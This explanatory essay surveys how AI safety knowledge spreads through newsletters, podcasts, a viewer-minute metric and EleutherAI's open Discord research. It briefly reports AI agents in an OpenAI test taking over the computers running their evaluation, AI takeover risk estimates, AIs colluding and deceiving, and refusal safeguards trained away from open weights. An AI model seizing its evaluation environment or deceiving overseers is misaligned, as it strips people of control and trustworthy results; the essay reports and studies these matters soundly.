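The same rules require that a significant error in an emailed issue be corrected in a later issue as well as on the web, so that the correction reaches people who read only the emails. Transformer's *Transformer Weekly — Nov 8*, from 2024, carried such a correction before the rules were written. Two days earlier, Hashim had written that the US AI Safety Institute was based on President Biden's executive order on AI. He had asked readers to reply with their thoughts, and some pointed out that the order doesn't mention the institute. In the correction,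 he added that repealing the order would probably still affect the institute's work.

### Mowshowitz and the AI Safety Newsletter in November 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz has been a trader, a game designer and a startup founder, according to the introduction to Spencer Greenberg's interview with him. His weekly posts and the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter serve very different readers. This is clear from comparing three issues from the same fortnight in November 2026, Mowshowitz's issues 194 and 195 and number 85 of the AI Safety Newsletter, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

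The contents list of issue 195 has 28 headings, from model upgrades and benchmarks to lawsuits, chips and jokes. The first 10,000 characters cover the introduction, the list, three sections and part of a fourth. If the other sections are about as long, the whole issue has perhaps 8,000 words, but section lengths vary so much that this estimate is very rough. The issue also leaves out the largest subjects, for which Mowshowitz had queued separate posts. In issue 194 he mentioned that he was about to give a talk on how to keep up with AI with limited time.

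Issue 85 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covers the US midterm elections and a dispute among people worried about AI over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing their models or to help the most responsible companies stay ahead. The midterm story is more than 500 words long. The newsletter appears about every two weeks, according to its archive, so a subscriber gets one or two short explanations for every two of Mowshowitz's long posts.

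The AI Safety Newsletter tells readers that they need no technical background, and the midterm story mostly keeps to this. For instance, it explains that companies want data centers because training with more computing power is one of the main ways to get more capable models. Mowshowitz explains much less. In issue 195 he gives one model's price as "$3/$15" without explaining that it costs $3 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $15 per million tokens of output. He compares two other models on "the ECI" without adding that this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. This saves regular readers time, but a newcomer would have to look something up in almost every paragraph.

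Mowshowitz shows readers more of his source material. He often reprints a post from X under its author's name, sometimes with replies, before commenting on it. In one section of issue 195, he reproduces a chief executive's long post about job applications written by AI and several responses to it, then gives his own view in two sentences. Readers can judge his view against the posts themselves, although he chooses which ones to reprint and where to cut them. By contrast, the midterm story in issue 85 paraphrases nearly everything. It refers to "one poll" and "some industry figures" without naming either in the text, so readers have to leave the newsletter to identify them.

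Mowshowitz's opinions are easy to spot because he writes in the first person. He answers one developer's claims about a small model in two sentences: "They say it is good. I don't believe them." This is clearly an opinion, but he gives no reasons for it, so readers have only their trust in him to go on. He also says when he knows little. In issue 194 he calls one new model probably good, then adds that he has heard almost nothing about it.

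The change from report to argument is harder to notice in the midterm story. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks begin with results and poll figures, and they caution that it is unclear how much AI affected the elections to Congress. Later they write that restrictions on data centers may be insufficient and that preventing a catastrophe may therefore require regulating AI development itself. They make this policy argument in the same even tone as the results and attribute it to nobody. They hedge it with "may" and give their reasoning, which readers can check. Still, a reader who came for the election results could mistake the policy conclusion for reported fact.

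The choice of examples also affects the impression readers get of the election results. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite the success of Tomorrow Together, a political committee that supports candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers, as striking, and report that it won all six races in which it spent money. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) covers two much larger funding networks. Public First, which also wants stricter regulation, had a lower success rate, with 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress winning. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided. Neither network's record shows much about how voters feel about AI, since many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little history on the subject.

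The issue also reports that voters restricted or rejected data centers in 44 of the 45 local and state questions with complete counts. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, so it too has a reason to emphasize some facts. The 44 results suggest that many communities dislike data centers, but nearly half of those results may come from one state.

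### Dependence on a few summarizers

If most of a field relies on the same few people for summaries of papers, a mistake by one of them can spread widely. Shah's main worry was an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, then become more confident because so many now agree. He thought nearly everyone in the field read his newsletter. If a claim appeared there, a researcher might hear it from five colleagues and mistake one opinion for five.

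Shah wasn't very worried, for two reasons. Each issue contained so much that people would forget most individual claims, so only ideas he repeated often could spread this way. And the clearest example of such an idea, his opposition to the way Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought about AI risk, had not persuaded the field. A commenter added that the format helped protect readers, because Shah's opinion appeared separately from the summary and they could see that he and the authors were different people. Shah wasn't fully convinced. He replied that journalism has the same feature and he still saw people agree with it uncritically.

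His first reason is weaker for small facts than for big ideas. Researchers have strong views on how to think about AI risk and will defend them. But few will check whether a method worked on three tasks or thirty, and hardly anyone was sending Shah corrections, so an error of that kind could pass unnoticed from a summary into conversations and literature reviews.

What a newsletter leaves out may matter more than the opinions it includes. In 2019 Shah planned to limit the risk of cascades by giving space to views he disagreed with. By 2021 he was choosing papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he wrote that other researchers would pick quite a different set. He was open about this and told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. Even so, readers can't argue with a paper that never appears in the newsletter, as they can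 with an opinion printed there.

The commenter's best remedy was to have more people write opinions, ideally two on the same paper. Someone who reads both Clark and Mowshowitz gets something like this, but only when the two cover the same work without relying on each other's account of it. It would be useful to measure how much the choices of a few writers narrow what the rest of the field sees. One could take the papers from one month, record which ones each newsletter covered, and ask researchers which ones they had heard of and where.

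### Who pays, and who has a stake

All of these writers have a stake in what they cover. Clark writes Import AI alongside his job at Anthropic, which sells AI models and tries to influence AI policy, so the competing models and proposed laws he covers can affect his own company. His item on halting AI progress counts slightly in his favor, because he gave the proposal a fair hearing even though a halt would hurt Anthropic's business. But one item can't show whether his job biases his coverage. A better test would compare how often he covers unflattering results about Anthropic and about its rivals.

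The usual defense is that people inside the field understand it better and that readers can allow for an interest they know about. This is a reasonable defense of Clark's opinions, because his position at Anthropic is widely known, but a weaker defense of his choice of subjects. He may also know things from work that he cannot write about, and readers have no way to allow for those.

The Center for AI Safety pays for its newsletter and uses it to raise money. Issue 66, *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, includes an appeal for donations and covers the Center's own AI dashboard as one of its topics. This is hardly deceptive, since readers can see whose newsletter it is. But the Center's case for donations is stronger when the risks look serious, and many readers learn how serious the risks are from the newsletter.

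Mowshowitz's newsletter is closer to the ordinary Substack model, with free weekly posts and optional paid subscriptions. Subscriptions keep a writer from depending on any single employer or donor, but they can also encourage the writer to tell paying readers what they already believe.

Transformer depends mainly on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and takes no advertising. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes it and also pays for journalists to work in other newsrooms. Hashim helps lead the Tarbell Center and, according to *About Transformer*, used to head communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Transformer's ethics rules bar funders from choosing or reviewing stories, and articles about a funder must disclose the connection. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for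 an AI company may not cover that company directly. The rules don't require staff to disclose friendships, which leaves a fairly large gap in a field where many people know one another.

Journalists have criticized the Tarbell Center's funding because it means that donors who are worried about AI are paying for news about AI. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*, among others, had taken fellows from the Center. Semafor had taken one too, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Semafor also reported that the fellows have complete editorial independence, as did the Center's director, Cillian Crosson, in the *Washington Examiner*'s *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The *Examiner* article includes a case in which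 a newsroom disclosed the funding. When a fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers that the institute partly funds the Center.

Such rules can stop a donor from changing an article, but the donor has already chosen which publication to fund. Transformer openly starts from the view that AI might soon transform society and pose societal-scale risks, though it also publishes people who disagree. Its reporters can be entirely independent and still spend their time on questions that follow from that view, while a newsletter that began by doubting it would need other funding.

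## What do podcasts contribute, and whom do they reach?

A podcast host can put an objection to a paper's authors and then question their answer. A newsletter writer can raise the same objection, but readers seldom hear the authors respond. How much the questioning reveals depends on the host and the kind of show.

Daniel Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, where he interviews researchers about their papers. He says on the show's Apple Podcasts page that he hopes to understand why they wrote each paper and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Podcasts that cover a wider range of topics include the 80,000 Hours Podcast, from a nonprofit that gives career advice; the Dwarkesh Podcast, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel; and The Cognitive Revolution, hosted by Nathan Labenz. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira argues with guests and callers about whether AI will kill everyone.

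### What does a two-hour task measure?

In episode *47* (2026), Filan interviewed David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Rein said horizons had doubled about every seven months for five or six years, and the best models had reached about two hours.

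Filan asked whose time METR counts, since people work at different speeds. Rein answered that METR looks for people with reasonable expertise in the area and takes the geometric mean of the time their successful attempts took. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a very slow person affects the result less. Rein agreed that an expert's failed attempt is evidence that a task is hard, but said METR would need many more attempts to use that evidence properly.

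Filan worried that this compresses the differences between tasks. Most people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, yet the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models can already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but still fail at fairly ordinary chores, so he wanted something closer to the number of actions a task requires, an idea he admitted was "mushy". A two-hour task need not be harder than a ten-minute one in every sense, which someone who sees only the chart could easily miss.

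Filan did not follow up on some other points. Rein described a hard cybersecurity task and said he thought METR had estimated its length without timing anyone. Filan next asked why so many of the tasks involve programming. He could have asked how many of the longest tasks had estimated lengths, because errors in those estimates would affect the end of the trend that people most want to extrapolate.

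Rein also estimated aloud that models could first do 15-minute tasks in the middle of 2023, with GPT-4. But going from two hours to 15 minutes takes three halvings of seven months each, which puts the date 21 months before the recording in late September 2025, at the end of 2023. Neither man had the dates to hand, and the conversation moved on. The slip is small, and Rein warned that he might have the years wrong, but such slips are typical when people discuss figures aloud. By the time the episode came out in January 2026, its description listed a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model.

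The field is also small enough that hosts and guests can share an employer. METR's page *Daniel Filan* listed Filan as a staff member working on risk assessment, and a later version says he has left. It isn't clear whether he worked there when he interviewed Rein.

A good interview can also reveal how confident authors are in the most memorable parts of their work. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, explained that the team tried to make the scenario's main points match what they thought most likely, then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. In the scenario, the AIs come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that outcome "maybe 10% or 20%", so its inclusion does not mean that the team expected it to happen.

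### Patel's interview with Christiano

Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto and appeared on Patel's podcast, so readers can compare his prepared lectures with his answers to the host's questions.

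According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano told the audience at the second lecture that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. His first answer in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, was similarly vague: "a pretty severe risk" over the next 6 to 12 months. When Patel asked, Christiano confirmed that he meant AIs taking over. Patel then asked how high he would put that risk, and Christiano said nearer to 10% than 1% over the next year, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

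The lectures did contain a figure, but for a different question. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours writes that Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate has no one-year limit. Christiano has attached a different condition to each number, but someone who hears 10%, one third and 50% in the same fortnight could think that he keeps changing his mind.

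Christiano also said in his opening answer that risk assessment and governance were probably not good enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Patel did not follow up on this, and his next questions were about takeover. Christiano sits on the OpenAI committee that oversees safety and security, so he was unusually well placed to explain what is missing. Patel introduced him as the former head of the US government's AI Safety Institute, but the written summary on the same page gives his former role as the institute's head of AI safety.

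80,000 Hours published recordings of the three lectures for its listeners, with an introduction by Wiblin, who called Christiano one of the most calibrated and thoughtful people he has ever met. The lectures gave Christiano time to lay out his evidence in order, which an interview seldom allows, but there was no interviewer to interrupt and ask him for a probability.

Some of the missing questions appear in newsletters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, goes through the episode point by point. Christiano discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He argued that humanity might struggle to recover if a far more capable model did the same. Mowshowitz thought many people's views depended on whether they believed this claim, and he doubted that they did. He listed several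 ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might have no further goal after getting its high score, or people might notice in time.

Mowshowitz also notices when a subject never comes up. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he writes that Patel's long interview with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had "essentially no talk about alignment at all". Patel spent much of it on whether models can learn on the job, a question that interests him greatly. An AXRP listener would probably be disappointed. But a general host has to divide a few hours among business, geopolitics and research, and his own interests help decide what gets dropped.

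In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel defends his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 against comments from readers and viewers, the first of whom asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI. His audience can challenge him this way, though he chooses which objections to answer.

Hosts also sell advertising. In an ad during *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview that covers AIs colluding and deceiving people, Patel recommends the AI model Grok as faster and cheaper than two rivals on questions about AI governance. An ad for Anthropic's Claude interrupts *Your Biggest Lever*, a Cognitive Revolution interview about careers in AI, nine minutes before the discussion of the tradeoffs of working at a frontier company. Listeners should know that some AI companies advertise on shows about AI risk, though neither ad proves that the sponsor influenced a question.

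### Debates, and debates that turn into agreement

On Doom Debates, the host, Shapira, defends a position himself. In *Bernie Sanders Goes Doomer, Dwarkesh's $20K Questions + A Live Alignment Debate*, a live show from April 2026, a caller named Will Lancer spent about 35 minutes questioning Yudkowsky's case for doom. Lancer repeated a question he had heard from a safety researcher, who asked why you would stay so attached to your morals if you found out they were all obviously fake. Shapira compared this to Christians he had known at college, who told him that without God they would go around stabbing people. Lancer answered that serious Christian philosophers no longer think that.

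Shapira then put the disagreement more directly, suggesting that Lancer found it intuitive that an AI would feel obliged to let its makers correct it, while Shapira himself expected an AI to act on whatever preferences it started with. His argument therefore holds only if those preferences are both wrong in some important way and hard to change, and a critic could dispute either claim. Alignment papers discuss both claims, but a reader can miss how much the argument depends on them until somebody disputes one.

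How much debate an episode contains depends largely on the guest. When the safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to the show in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Shapira recalled their joke that their last conversation was "not really a doom debate, it's just doom". He added that viewers like a guest they can trust. Byrnes came to argue that future AI will probably be ruthless in a way that today's chatbots are not, and Shapira called him extremely credible before he began. Shapira may still have asked useful questions, but neither of them was trying to show that Byrnes was wrong.

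Unplanned agreement between podcast guests can be informative. Patel invited Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, expecting a debate. He reports that they agreed on much more than he expected (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo thought the chance was more than 50%. Both thought that even a 20% chance justified a serious plan.

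### Who listens

Public audience figures for these shows are patchy. On the podcast app Castbox, Filan's *AXRP* has 82 subscribers and 1,733 plays for 60 episodes, or roughly 29 plays per episode. Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80,000 Hours Podcast* has 6,058 subscribers and 290,465 plays for 298 episodes, or roughly 975 per episode. Most people listen on other apps, so these figures are a poor guide to either show's total audience, but they suggest that the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the more general show, has an audience many times larger. That audience may also be changing. The show's Castbox description refers to conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", whereas 80,000 Hours now presents the show on Apple Podcasts as being about artificial intelligence.

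Influence may depend more on who listens. The day after Patel released the Christiano episode, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that it had added to his reasons for expecting transformative AI within months rather than years. In Häggström (2026), *Timelines are getting crazy short*, he says that this shift had begun before the episode and that Christiano's record gives his words considerable weight. It's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the argument and how much from the speaker. Häggström also writes about AI risk, so he was not a typical listener.

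### Viewer-minutes per dollar

The most detailed public attempt to compare AI safety channels came out in September 2025. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, wanted to do for AI safety what the evaluator GiveWell does for global health charities. They began with YouTube, including filmed podcasts, because the data were easiest to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

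views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight

The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. The fidelity weight reflects how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, has a fidelity weight of 1. The message weight runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear. The score is the total divided by the cost in dollars.

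Suppose a two-hour episode gets 20,000 views. If viewers watch 33% of it on average, the total is 20,000 × 120 × 0.33 = 792,000 viewer-minutes. If they watch 12%, it is 288,000. Multiplying by weights of 6, 0.5 and 1 and dividing by an invented cost of $10,000 gives a score of about 238 per dollar in the first case and 86 in the second.

Abramovitch and Chen collected view counts and video lengths with a script. They used creators' own viewing data where they could get it and otherwise assumed that people watch 33% of each video. They included the value of unpaid work in costs and subtracted revenue. Good channels scored about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They calculated that YouTube advertising buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10. Those two figures have no quality weights, so the gap is smaller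 than it looks. For example, a channel with a combined weight of 3 and a score of 150 gets 50 actual minutes per dollar.

They concluded that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips. The Cognitive Revolution was an exception, but its score depended heavily on their decision to subtract revenue from costs. They put the show's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so they divided by $250,000. Dividing by the full costs would have made its score a third as high. They left out Patel's show because few people they asked thought of him as an AI safety YouTuber, although Chen argued for including it because important people watch it.

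### Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the podcast The Inside View and posts short clips on TikTok, disputed Abramovitch's data in the comments. Viewers watched an average of 12% of his most viewed podcasts, so he thought that the 33% figure overstated podcast viewing by about a factor of three. The entry for the podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, used all 17 million views on the institute's channel, but he counted closer to 1 million for the podcast itself. Some shows also bought views through advertising. Abramovitch replied that the shows' costs include the advertising, and confirmed that he had counted the whole channel.

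The largest dispute was over Trazzi's clips. He wrote that the estimate of their viewing time was too low by a factor of ten, and that he had spent $8,000, not $24,000. His figures raised the score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch thought $24,000 was, if anything, too low, because Trazzi had worked for 13 weeks and had asked a funder for $2,000 a week. Counting his unpaid time, as was done for other creators, would bring the cost to $26,000.

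Trazzi accepted that cost for the sake of argument and reported 4.15 million minutes watched, or 160 per dollar. He described the 160 as viewer-minutes without quality weights, but compared it with the 18 he had earlier called quality-adjusted. The 18 appears to be unweighted, since 18 times $24,000 is about a tenth of the minutes he later reported. If the 389 includes weights, the 18 isn't a fair baseline for it.

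The score depends on the weights as much as on the missing minutes. Abramovitch, who had encouraged people to enter their own weights, gave the clips a combined weight of about 0.1, partly because he thought that short extracts from other people's podcasts convey a message poorly. Trazzi replied that most of the viewing time came from clips of two to four minutes and that his audience was older and richer than he would have expected on TikTok. He first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, then halved it after comparing it with the weights given to other shows, and ended with a combined weight of about 1. At the agreed cost, the clips score 16 with Abramovitch's weights and 160 with Trazzi's.

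His evidence for Miles's high audience weight was also thin. He asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and all of them mentioned Miles first. He had met about 46 of them at a San Francisco venue and a social event, and he acknowledged the likely bias. Miles thought the cost estimate of $1 million was more than three times his actual funding, though Chen explained that it was meant to include the value of his time. Miles also noted that the estimate left out his videos for the channel Computerphile, which accounted for most of his viewership.

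The estimate leaves out audio-only listening, which is particularly unfair to podcasts. Labenz told Abramovitch that The Cognitive Revolution gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube, yet the estimate includes all of the show's production costs and only its video audience. If audio accounted for as many minutes as video, at the same quality, the show's score would double.

### What watch time misses

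Even perfect viewing data wouldn't show whether anyone learned or did anything. A minute counts the same whether the viewer is taking notes or doing the dishes, and whether they are new to the subject or a researcher on a hundredth episode. When one commenter reranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first. Abramovitch defended minutes as the measure by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting less than a minute. The challenge is reasonable, but it depends on a link between viewing time and action that nobody in the discussion had measured.

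Viewers' actions can sometimes be counted. Trazzi cited a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI and led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. A joint video by the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but fewer emails, which Trazzi attributed to Siliconversations having devoted its whole video to the request. Email counts can't show whether the emails changed a vote, and they would be useless for ranking podcasts that explain research.

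Surveys can also measure changes in belief, though the available figures come from people promoting their own work. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these risks, wrote that surveys found a lasting change of mind in an average of 22% of people exposed to its media work. He used this to estimate that the work had changed 1.8 million minds, but the total relies mostly on circulation figures that he thought might be too high.

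No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask people working in AI safety whether a podcast or video brought them into the field. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes surveys from 2020 and 2023 in which Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people, including lab employees, staff at policy and technical organizations, and promising newcomers, what had influenced their careers. The funder was partly evaluating its own grants, and respondents had to remember influences from years before. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Surveys of people in the field can find more cases like these, but they miss listeners who heard the same arguments and stayed in their old jobs, so they can't show how likely an episode is to change a career.

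## How is research done on open Discord and Slack servers?

On a few chat servers, members do research that anyone who joins can watch or help with, whereas newsletters and podcasts mostly cover finished research. The best-documented case is EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. It is now a nonprofit research institute that still works mainly through a public server. Nearly all the evidence about its methods comes from its own members, who have an interest in presenting them well.

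### From a channel message to a language model

OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-3 but kept the model private. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the idea of copying it came up on a server run by Shawn Presser, a programmer. Connor Leahy had seen a paper that seemed to bring training at that scale within reach, and he posted about it, apparently as a joke. Another member replied "this but unironically". Their discussion filled Presser's channels for a while, and then they moved to their own server.

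Google supplied the first computing power, through Leahy, who still had free access to many of its TPUs (chips designed for machine learning) from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2. The group didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

They also needed text to train on, since OpenAI had not released its own collection. Volunteers spent months assembling the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, and released a preprint on 1 January 2021. One volunteer, a web developer named Laurence Golding, had joined the server out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post. He spent the next month collecting and processing data, and he is fourth of the twelve authors on the paper.

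The next day the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would provide enough GPUs to train a model as large as GPT-3. Instead of paying, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently and do two things it had already planned: publish the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run.

Then a global shortage of GPUs delayed the work. The volunteers had already trained two small models on Google's chips, but didn't release them for months because they didn't think anyone would care. The models attracted interest from the press and many users when they came out in March 2021. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) followed that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. By mid-2021 the group had code that could handle GPT-3's full 175 billion parameters, but it never released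 a model of that size. Volunteers wrote the code in their spare time, but donated hardware limited what they could train.

### How a project runs

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people work. Apart from a few channels for administrators, every channel is open to everyone who joins, and people count as members if they consider themselves members. Some channels are for general discussion and others belong to a single project. A typical project went roughly like this:

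1. Somebody had an idea, often after reading a new paper or working on another project, and discussed it in a general channel.
2. That person usually ran the first experiments alone.
3. If others became interested, the person recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing power.
4. The project might then get its own channel. Members who were not involved could read it like an informal newsletter, and sometimes stopped to fix a bug or share what they knew.
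5. Members commented on the code and the paper, and the group announced the finished work to the whole server.

Nearly all of this happened in writing, so people on opposite sides of the world could work together without meeting, and newcomers could read how a project had reached its current state if they could find the messages. Phang and colleagues think Discord's association with video games also helped, because the joking tone made researchers more willing to mention half-supported guesses and failed experiments. Failed experiments rarely appear in published papers, so mentioning them could save other researchers a lot of wasted work.

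Newcomers usually need a smaller task than "help with the project". A page for one of EleutherAI's code libraries lists unwritten features, such as a new way to evaluate results. It invites readers to submit the code and gives the Discord channel for discussing it. This works for a programmer who can judge which task is feasible. Someone who has never done research needs more guidance, and for years the server had no regular way to provide it.

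In August 2025 EleutherAI tried to fix this with the Summer of Open AI Research, an online program that grew out of a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. The program is unrelated to the company OpenAI. The second edition's project descriptions, in EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026), show how much a project lead now decides in advance. One safety project, on predicting which prompts will keep a model from learning unwanted behavior in training, takes one to four people for 20 to 25 hours a week. The lead lists two papers to read first, the experiments to run, and the expected output, a technical report and a workshop paper. Other projects need as little as six hours a week.

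Participants get credit on any publication. Phang and colleagues give no rule for who becomes an author or in what order, a strange omission in a paper about a laboratory where anyone can join a project halfway through. Golding's place on the Pile paper suggests that tedious data work earned a lot of credit. Two papers from the 2025 program have nine and ten authors.

### How many members contribute?

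No source gives the share of the server's members who contribute to research. Phang and colleagues write only that many members join no project but still answer questions and take part in discussions. According to EleutherAI's website, the institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators, so fewer than 30 people work with it regularly.

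The 2025 summer program has better figures. In a retrospective, EleutherAI reports that it expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, two of which stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end. That is 70% of those accepted, which is high for unpaid work, but less than a fifth of applicants. Participants also knew the program would last only a few weeks.

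By May 2026 the program had led to at least four workshop papers, the first publication for most of the participants who worked on them. The papers were about piano music, audio compression, how vision models handle space, and reducing false statements by language models. Only the last is close to AI safety, so the program looks more like general research training than a direct source of safety results.

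A few volunteers took on much larger roles. Shivanshu Purohit heard about the project on another Discord server, watched for a while, and began to take AI safety seriously because other members did. He says that friends he made there helped him find his first stable job, and by 2023 he was one of three people running the new institute. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, started by reading without posting and became third author of the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI chose these stories for its own anniversary post, so they don't show how newcomers typically fared.

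### Volunteers leave

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiastic volunteers often drifted away, delivered work late or never delivered it. Success also caused problems for the server, because people who had learned to do research there could now get paid to do it elsewhere. Leahy and Sid Black, two of the three founders, left to run Conjecture, an alignment company. Others started organizations for medical AI and for training models on human preferences.

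In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute funded by donations and grants because, according to its announcement, most contributors could not keep up research on top of a 40-hour job. EleutherAI also said that more than twenty regular contributors were by then doing research full-time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* took this to mean that they would all work for EleutherAI, but the announcement doesn't explicitly say so. If they did, the staff has since shrunk.

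EleutherAI's server is still open to anyone, but its rules for beginners have changed. In 2022 Phang and colleagues described people with almost no background in computer science leading projects within weeks. EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, and it directs beginners to the summer program, so they now have to apply for the kind of help that members once gave informally. It still offers mentoring and computing power to outsiders, and EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports members in more than thirty countries.

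### Safety work in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI had a channel for alignment from early on, along with reading groups and a few posts on the AI Alignment Forum. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) summarizes its largest safety project, done with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, on models whose weights anyone can download. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The team instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

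They did this by filtering the training text with a program that searched for about 6,000 terms typical of writing on biological threats. The program either dropped every document containing two or more of these terms or passed it to a small language model for a second check. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the filtering. The best filtered models scored close to random guessing on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions testing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with no notable loss in other subjects.

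The researchers next tried to undo their own safeguard by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. But when the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. So filtering gives little protection if a model can search the web for the missing information. The test questions cover related, less dangerous knowledge, and the result may not carry over to much larger models.

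*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites the paper as a publication of ICLR 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* cites it beside an open question the company wants applicants to study, whether filters can reliably find dangerous text without discarding a lot of harmless science. The team also released 18 models, and the page for one of them, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, directs users who need help to a channel on the Discord server.

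It's less clear how much the open method contributed to the project. It had ten authors, partners at two large institutions, and a government-backed computing cluster for the tampering experiments. The summary acknowledges about 25 other people but doesn't describe volunteers picking up tasks in a public channel. The clearest link with the early days is that the team developed the filters on GPUs donated by CoreWeave. In 2026 EleutherAI is also studying deception and models' awareness of being tested, and runs a program with FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, on the safety of open-weight models.

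### Three other communities

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal parts to work out what algorithms it has learned. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* compares this to recovering a program's source code from the version a computer runs. The field suits volunteers because many experiments use small models, need little computing power and give results within hours. *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that people who wanted to work in the field could not find enough projects, or enough people to lead projects. Its author therefore set up a server where members could propose their own projects, and invited even those who doubted they were good enough.

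The Mechanistic Interpretability Website, a community site, describes a Discord server with a weekly reading group that invites the papers' authors. The site credits the group with starting collaborations but gives no count of them or of any resulting papers, and it's hard to tell how active the server still is. The comments on Logan's *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work* show how such a collaboration might begin. Sparse autoencoders separate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. After four months of progress, Logan published a list of ideas he had not yet tried, which he called half-baked, and a reader offered to get in touch on Discord and help.

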